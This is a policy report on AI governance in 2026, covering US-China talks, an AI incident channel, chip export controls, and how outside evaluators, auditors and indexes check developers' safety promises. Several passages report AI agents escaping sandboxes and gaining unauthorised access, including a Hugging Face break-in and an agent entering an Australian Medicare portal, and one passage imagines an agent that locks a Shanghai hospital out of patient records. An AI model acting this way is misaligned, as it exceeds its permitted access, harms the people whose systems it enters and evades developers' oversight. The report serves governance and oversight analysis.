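The better evidence that declarations have an effect is the institutions they led to. Bletchley led to the International AI Safety Report. The UK government announced that leaders in Seoul had agreed to link their national institutes in a network that would share information about models and incidents. The network still existed two years later under a new name, and the signatories of the Paris call gave it a role in their common framework for testing. The Global Digital Compact, also a non-binding text, led to the UN panel and dialogue. Some governments might have set up their own institutes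 anyway, but an international network or panel needs a joint decision. So far these bodies have studied, tested and discussed, and cases in which a declaration made a developer withhold a model are much harder to find.

Norms take longer to judge, and cybersecurity has a longer record than AI. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) proposes cyber policy as a blueprint for AI. In 2018 Macron launched another open text, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which states, companies and civil society groups could all sign. The United States stayed out at first but joined in 2021, so a country that declines to sign at first may still join later. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online, one of which was not to damage other countries' critical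 infrastructure. Governments now cite these norms when they accuse one another of breaking them. This has made attacks easier to condemn, but the norms have not reliably prevented them.

### The Montreal Protocol

Some weak agreements become strong ones. In 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, promising to cooperate on research but not to limit any chemical. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying gases, by the end of the century. In 1990 the members decided to phase out CFCs, and every UN member eventually joined the protocol.

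The protocol's design helped. Expert panels regularly reassess the science, and a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without each country having to ratify the change. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to join. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for alternatives. Supporters of the September call could copy much of this, starting with the scientific panel and adding limits later.

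But CFCs were an easier problem than AI. A small number of companies made them, officials could count them in tonnes, and manufacturers such as DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. Dangerous capability has no agreed unit, and a more capable model has no harmless substitute. Scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica by 1985, but nobody has made a comparable observation for most of the feared AI catastrophes. No government thought that making more CFCs than its rivals would give it a military advantage.

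The United States was among the countries pressing for limits on CFCs in 1987, but in 2026 it opposes international control of AI. This also affects the trade measures, because the closest equivalent for AI would be to deny chips to countries that stay out, and American companies design most of the chips that developers use for training. The Netherlands, which signed both autumn texts, has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, and the US government already uses its export rules to influence where ASML may sell them.

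## What the United States and China have agreed

The American government rejects global control of AI, but it has agreed to discuss the dangers directly with China. By early December 2026 the two governments had put in writing that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials should hold a dialogue on AI, and that the two countries should set up an incident channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. None of this limits what a developer in either country may train or release.

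### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to start talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the meeting ended without a joint statement. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

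In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again, this time in Peru, and affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the affirmation. The Los Angeles Times describes it as a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the published wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI could still analyse the radar and satellite data on which a president would base that decision.

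Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel, though an American official said its form was still undecided.

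In September, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel but settled little else about it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the new AI dialogue, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The talks were part of a round of trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later Xi visited Washington, and both governments announced the dialogue and the channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 19 November, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

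### The American and Chinese accounts

After the September meeting, the two governments published nearly the same text on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese government published an account, while American officials described the results in interviews.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
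| September: the talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| September: next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| September: incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen: safety rules | Trump, in an interview: "at least minimum guardrails" | Xi: more communication and coordination against safety risks |
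| Shenzhen: human control | Bessent, in an interview: people involved in any military decision | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |

The White House also claimed in September that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This difference is harmless as long as both sides mean the same systems, but it shows that an American report of what China agreed to needs checking against the Chinese version.

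In an interview with NBC, Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" for AI but admitted that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told reporters the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no guardrails, and presents human control of AI as Xi's own view, not as a joint commitment. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may want each country to regulate its own companies in a similar way, but neither government has published a plan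 for doing so.

### People in military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions.

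Bessent's two phrases would have different effects. Some warships already carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by themselves, because a crew would react too slowly. A rule covering any military decision would forbid this, while one covering only major actions probably would not, though somebody would have to define "major". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

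Both armed forces have reasons to prefer a loose definition. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on its recommendations. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike takes part in the decision but leaves most of it to the AI.

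Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. But the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is firmer, because each government published it and would find it awkward to deny, while the evidence for the wider military agreement is an interview with an official from one government.

### Whether the incident channel works

In mid-November the channel was not yet operating, according to a Reuters report that VOA (2026) summarises. The two sides still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said in New York on 10 November that the Shenzhen talks would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reprints parts of the speech). United Daily News reported that the next round would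 take place on 27 November. By early December neither government appeared to have published results from that round or announced that the channel was working.

The talks depend on the trade relationship because the same officials handle both. This gives the talks senior attention, but a trade dispute could halt them. The two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks safety talks have become less likely because of a scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly ended up in China. She told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that Beijing sees infighting in Washington and does not know whom to talk to.

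### What an incident channel needs

A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the United States and China would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. The deadline for those reports matters because if a developer waits a week to tell its own government, most of the time when a warning could help other countries has passed.

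The two governments then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's, since the agents took data without shutting anything down. A low threshold brings earlier warnings, but it also causes more false alarms and forces governments to admit more embarrassing failures. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House left this choice open when it announced the channel.

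Each side also needs named people who will answer at any hour and know enough about the technology to understand the message. Triolo suggests placing them in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not reveal who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. Washington and Moscow solved this problem for nuclear and missile notifications in the late 1980s by opening centres staffed around the clock. A line without that routine can fail in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for the two sides to make a habit of talking before the first emergency.

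Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. For most other incidents, technical staff could exchange the facts first, which would keep a minor accident from turning into a dispute between presidents.

Finally, the United States and China must agree on what they can leave out of their warnings. A useful warning may reveal what a secret model can do, how a company monitors it, or which flaw the model exploited. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well they protect such information.

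### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American developer is testing a model's cyber abilities, and one of the agents escapes from its sandbox through an unknown flaw in widely used software. It enters a hospital network in Shanghai and, while looking for more computing power, locks the staff out of patient records. The staff can see that the intrusion comes from an American data centre, but they cannot tell whether a spy agency, a criminal or a runaway agent is behind it.

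The developer may not know either. In July, OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own tests. A channel that only carried reports from developers would have delivered its warning just as late. The country under attack therefore has to be able to ask the first question. With a working channel, the response could go like this:

1. The hospital reports the intrusion to the Chinese authorities. They decide that the danger to patients meets the agreed threshold.
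2. The Chinese duty officer sends the American one the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses it came from and a sample of the commands, and asks whether an American AI system could be responsible.
3. The American officer passes these details to the main developers and data centre operators, who compare them with their own records. One developer finds a match and stops its test.
4. The American officer confirms the cause and sends a list of the accounts, passwords and files the agent used, so that the hospital can remove its access.
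5. Technical staff stay in contact until the hospital is running normally and both sides are satisfied that no agent is still active.

The hardest problem in the fourth step is how much to tell Beijing about the unknown flaw. If the American government describes it, Chinese intelligence could use it against other targets. If the government says nothing, the hospital remains open to the same attack. One compromise is to tell the software's maker at once and send the hospital a temporary way to block the attack without fully explaining the flaw. This protects the hospital less well than a full explanation would, and the Chinese side would know that something had been left out.

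Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the American explanation, because a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could call it an accident too. The explanation would be more convincing if the intrusion stopped within minutes of the question and the United States sent records it would normally keep secret. Both governments would probably answer faster if they had agreed beforehand that a notification is not an admission of legal fault.

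A channel can limit the damage from such an accident but does not prevent it. In a column for Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, Abiri (2026) proposes that the dialogue next take up rules for what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would not cover the Shanghai case unless they also applied to tests inside the company.

### Chips, data centres and Pax Silica

While officials negotiated over safety, their governments were competing for the chips needed to train frontier models. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, including many chips made abroad with American technology. In November 2026 the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence was Nvidia's H200, which Reuters calls second-tier. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips.

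Chinese companies were not allowed to buy advanced American chips, but WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* explains that they trained models on rented ones in data centres in Southeast Asia. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule against this, which requires exporters to get a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

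The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to the Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the United States closed both routes completely, China would lose about 40% of this expected computing power. In practice the loss would be smaller, because enforcement is never complete and Chinese companies would look for other suppliers.

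China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and Beijing called the curbs "economic coercion". But on 24 November it extended the suspension of its own export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted.

In December 2025 the United States also launched Pax Silica, an initiative with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel to secure the supply chains behind AI. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined as well. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry depends on. The declaration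 covers who controls AI technology, but not how safely anyone develops it. A day after signing, Singapore appeared on the list of places that need a licence for American chips.

The State Department says Pax Silica is not meant to isolate any country. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the declaration by criticising "closed, exclusive groupings" and saying that AI should benefit all of humanity.

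### How large the American lead is

Trump says that the United States leads in AI "by a lot". Bessent estimates that China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips. But in early 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models because its developers can use imported or rented chips, copy published methods and learn from competitors' products.

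In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. The memo did not say that the Chinese government had endorsed this. Distillation can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is, because the follower may be able to reproduce the leader's results without being able to produce the next advance.

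The gap appears wider in company valuations and computing power. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told the Los Angeles Times in May that OpenAI was valued at nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said that leaders of China's top AI laboratories openly complained that they had too little computing power, and that some thought they might never catch up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up.

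### The argument from Chinese competition

"Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after returning from Shenzhen. The case against slowing down starts from this idea. If the first country to build AI that can improve itself gains a permanent lead, and China would carry on while American developers waited, then American restraint would give that lead to an authoritarian rival. The United States would face the same dangerous technology with less influence over it. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that because of this winner-takes-all logic, formal talks with China on AI governance had almost no support among American policymakers.

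Some specialists doubt that China is running the same race. Scott Kennedy, also of CSIS, says that the Chinese see several races and are concentrating on using AI throughout their economy, in factories, robots and connected devices. Remler thinks China has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. The disagreement matters for negotiations. If China is not trying to build self-improving AI, it gives up little by promising restraint, but if it is only short of chips, it might abandon the promise once the shortage ends. The Los Angeles Times adds that China could use its weaker position to win concessions, as Washington believes China did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

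Another reply accepts that there is a race and holds that chip controls give the leader time to be careful. Amodei's plan for pacing follows this reasoning, since it would keep the controls while seeking an agreement with China. Suppose, for example, that the United States is seven months ahead, both countries advance at the same speed, and American developers then slow to half speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so China catches up after 14 months. If chip controls hold China to three quarters of the original speed, the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month and lasts 28 months. Even without controls, a single six-week delay by every American developer would use up about a fifth of the lead.

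The calculation treats the two speeds as independent, which probably overstates the danger of slowing down, because a follower that learns from the leader's models has less to copy when the leader releases fewer of them. But the calculation also omits the drawbacks of controls. In Geneva, complaints about controls displaced the discussion of runaway AI. Controls also give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that Washington cannot restrict. If China succeeds, the United States will have lost its means of slowing China and may have no agreement to replace it. Controls are therefore most useful if the United States uses the time they provide to negotiate.

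The third reply is that a country does not win by building a system it cannot control. A system that escapes its developers could damage hospitals, banks or power grids anywhere, and the country that built it would be among the first exposed. Each government therefore has a reason to want the other's developers to be careful, even if the two agree on nothing else. But the shared danger gives neither a reason to trust the other's promises, and in the race models it is not enough to stop rivals from cutting corners. Mutual restraint would also require each country to see enough of the other's work to notice cheating, and the 2026 agreements include no way to do that.

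Bessent thinks that cooperation and competition can proceed separately. He says that limits on military AI have "nothing to do with competition", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American developers to stay ahead. Keeping the two separate works for a narrow promise that weakens neither side's position, such as answering an emergency call, but it would not work for a common limit on capability. A country that insists on staying ahead cannot accept a limit that its rival might also reach.

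### What China proposes

Xi's demand that AI stay under human control predates the meetings with Trump. The same idea appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative that China published in October 2023, so its inclusion in the Shenzhen account is weak evidence of a new concession. The initiative also says all countries should have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes exclusive groups and barriers that keep others from the technology. Chinese officials can therefore cite the same document to call for safety and to object to chip controls.

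In July 2025 China followed this with a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented at a conference in Shanghai. Much of the plan concerns development, including data centres, shared data, open-source models and help for poorer countries. Its safety section calls for risk assessments, a system for testing models, different rules for different levels of risk, and exchanges of information about threats and emergencies. An incident channel would fit that last item well. The plan treats the United Nations as the main place for negotiation. It sets no capability thresholds and does not specify when a developer should stop.

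At the same conference, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally planned for Shanghai. China presents it as a way to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries. It would also give China a leading role in an institution on its own territory and a response to American-led groups such as Pax Silica. Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme" makes American membership very unlikely while he is in office. The bilateral dialogue avoids this dispute because neither country has to recognise the other's preferred institution.

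In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed AI safety commitments organised by a national industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier risks. These commitments overlap with the Seoul commitments but do not include the promise to stop when safeguards fall short.

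In Washington in September, Xi called on the two countries to use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Beijing links cooperation on safety to access to technology. The American government wants to separate them, because the chips that would make China a more willing partner would also make it a stronger rival. The incident channel is one of the few proposals that both governments can accept without resolving this disagreement.

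## How anyone checks whether the promises are kept

Most pledges that companies and governments made between 2023 and 2026 named nobody to check them. Outside researchers have filled part of the gap by scoring companies against their promises, mainly using documents the companies chose to publish. Evaluators who work inside a company can see far more, but the company limits what they may examine and reveal.

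### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers searched company documents published by the end of 2024 for evidence that each company did each thing. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

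The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. The companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, but half of them made no such material and passed automatically, while the other half averaged 84%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. The results section gives 22.9%, which must be a mistake, because with eleven zeros and no score above two thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the American AI safety institute test their models.

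A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to explain how, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A point can also overstate what a company does. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The researchers also could not tell what the companies would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show compliance and require companies to publish it, for example in a report after six months.

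### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

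Almost all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a clear point at which development would pause, and a systematic search for unknown dangers. The missing pause point matters most here because the signatories had promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks within their thresholds. But these scores rate only the written frameworks, so a company could ignore an excellent framework and still keep its score.

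### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, grades companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and the institute averaged their grades.

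| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but not answering also directly lowers a company's score, because the experts have less evidence to credit and taking part in the survey is one of the indicators. That effect could explain the whole gap between Z.ai and Alibaba, but the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too large for that to be the only cause.

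The highest grade in any area was Anthropic's B+ for sharing information. The lowest grades were for plans to prevent a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival. No company got more than a D+ there, and six of the nine failed. The reviewers also complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own.

OpenAI ranked first in the index for risk assessment because of its broad tests and varied outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet against the rules about a week earlier, but the public learned of this only after the Hugging Face break-in. Because the index was built on public documents, the experts grading the companies could not have taken the incident into account.

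### Risk reports and their reviewers

In a risk report, a developer shows readers the argument it wants to make. A reviewer who can read the unredacted version can compare that argument with internal evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed important employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models.

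These reviews can criticize the company. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and its earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR could publish its findings but could not require Anthropic to change the report.

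METR later got much deeper access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a common capability index, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Including other developers' models reduced this to 1.4 times.

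Readers cannot determine which figure is better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much of the argument they are taking on trust.

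Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic declared it had met its automated-research threshold. The assessment may have hastened the declaration, but Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November that the company already planned to report where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

Reviewers can also cover several companies at once. For a report in May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read the models' reasoning. Each company received a private report and had to approve any disclosure of its non-public evidence, but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A company that refused a reasonable disclosure would compare badly with the other three.

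### Tests before release

Outside testers can examine a model directly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had all tested its model o3. The testers received early versions and release candidates. Taxpayers fund the institutes, while private testers depend on donors or developers' fees. OpenAI reports the results in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it usually decides how much of a bad result the public sees.

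Both institutes test under agreements with the developers, and a bad result does not by itself stop a release. But governments have other powers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Tests of a finished model also come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. A tester who receives only the model cannot find out whether the company monitors every internal use, or what its staff do when an alarm goes off.

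### The network of institutes

The national institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded it in November 2024. China is not a founding member, so the network can check Chinese developers only by testing models that anyone can download.

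The members have run several joint tests to find out whether different institutes get the same result from the same model. These tests help because two institutes can easily disagree about a model just because one gave it better tools or more attempts. In one test, led by Singapore and Japan, they tried two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, to check whether safeguards that work in English also work in the other languages. In a later exercise they tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

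The joint tests did not give every member access to unreleased models. The British and American institutes have agreements with leading developers, while most other members rely on released models or on what those two tell them. A government without access can help design a test, but it cannot check a developer's claim about a model that nobody outside the company has used. Members also differ greatly in what they could do with access. Britain started its institute with £100 million, Canada gave its own C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress set aside $10 million for the American one in 2024. Kenya joined without a dedicated institute.

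### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are supposed to see the procedures as well as the model. Amodei promised them employee-level access at Anthropic on 12 September, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Negotiations were difficult. According to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared the findings could leak trade secrets.

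Anthropic announced its first arrangements on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. The terms vary widely:

| Evaluator | Staff and duration | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with company computers and office space | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; it can publicly dispute redactions |
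| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow review | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Its own report after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |

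OpenAI also chose METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR can set its own priorities there. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks more like contract work than independent evaluation.

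Anthropic has come close to its promise with one evaluator, METR. METR's access has clear exceptions, but it can publish a damaging conclusion even if Anthropic objects. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators not to own shares in the company they evaluate, though Anthropic still chooses the evaluators.

OpenAI has so far delivered much less than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four outside groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards exist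 yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because a model of that kind was responsible for most of the July break-in. If Transluce found the same tendency in a similar model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives its unredacted findings, but not the public. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, so telling it has some value, but this does not help a competitor or a government decide whether OpenAI is keeping its promises.

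Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. Readers will then know that something is missing, but they may not know whether it was important.

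OpenAI may also keep information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Both reasons are legitimate, but either could also be used to hide something embarrassing. Withholding material from an evaluator is riskier than having the evaluator redact it from the report, because an evaluator that never sees the material can't take it into account and may reach the wrong conclusion.

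Even complete access changes little if nobody acts on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if the findings "carry little weight in actual decisions". Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. This protects its report, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop a training run because of the report's findings.

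### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House accord requires its signatories to hire external auditors but does not define how auditors differ from evaluators. OpenAI wrote that its four embedded assessments also support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, since the accord requires much less than Altman promised.

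Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace. Companies normally pay the auditors they hire, and an auditor that depends on the fee has a reason not to upset the client. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to common standards, and regulators can punish them and investors can sue them. AI auditing doesn't have standards or enforcement as developed as these. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a start. It sets minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to document its own conditions at OpenAI.

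Under the accord, a bad finding goes to the company's board committee, but no one is required to publish it. A signatory could therefore meet every deadline while the public learned only that it had an auditor. Congress or a state could change this by requiring audits by law.

### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

Reviewers and auditors examine a company at intervals, but the company should report an incident as soon as something goes wrong. Its report may be the only warning other organisations get. The company writes the report from its own records, so its reliability depends on how well the company monitors its models and how honestly it describes what it finds.

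In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government in September. The government therefore learned of the breach between 63 and 121 days after it happened, depending on the exact dates.

The delay had two parts, and they need different remedies. Between June and August, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, so even a strict duty to report would have had no effect. Only better monitoring, or a check at the portal that recognised the intruder, could have shortened this part. Between August and September, OpenAI knew but the Australian government did not, and a rule requiring a first notice within three days of discovery would have removed almost all of that wait.

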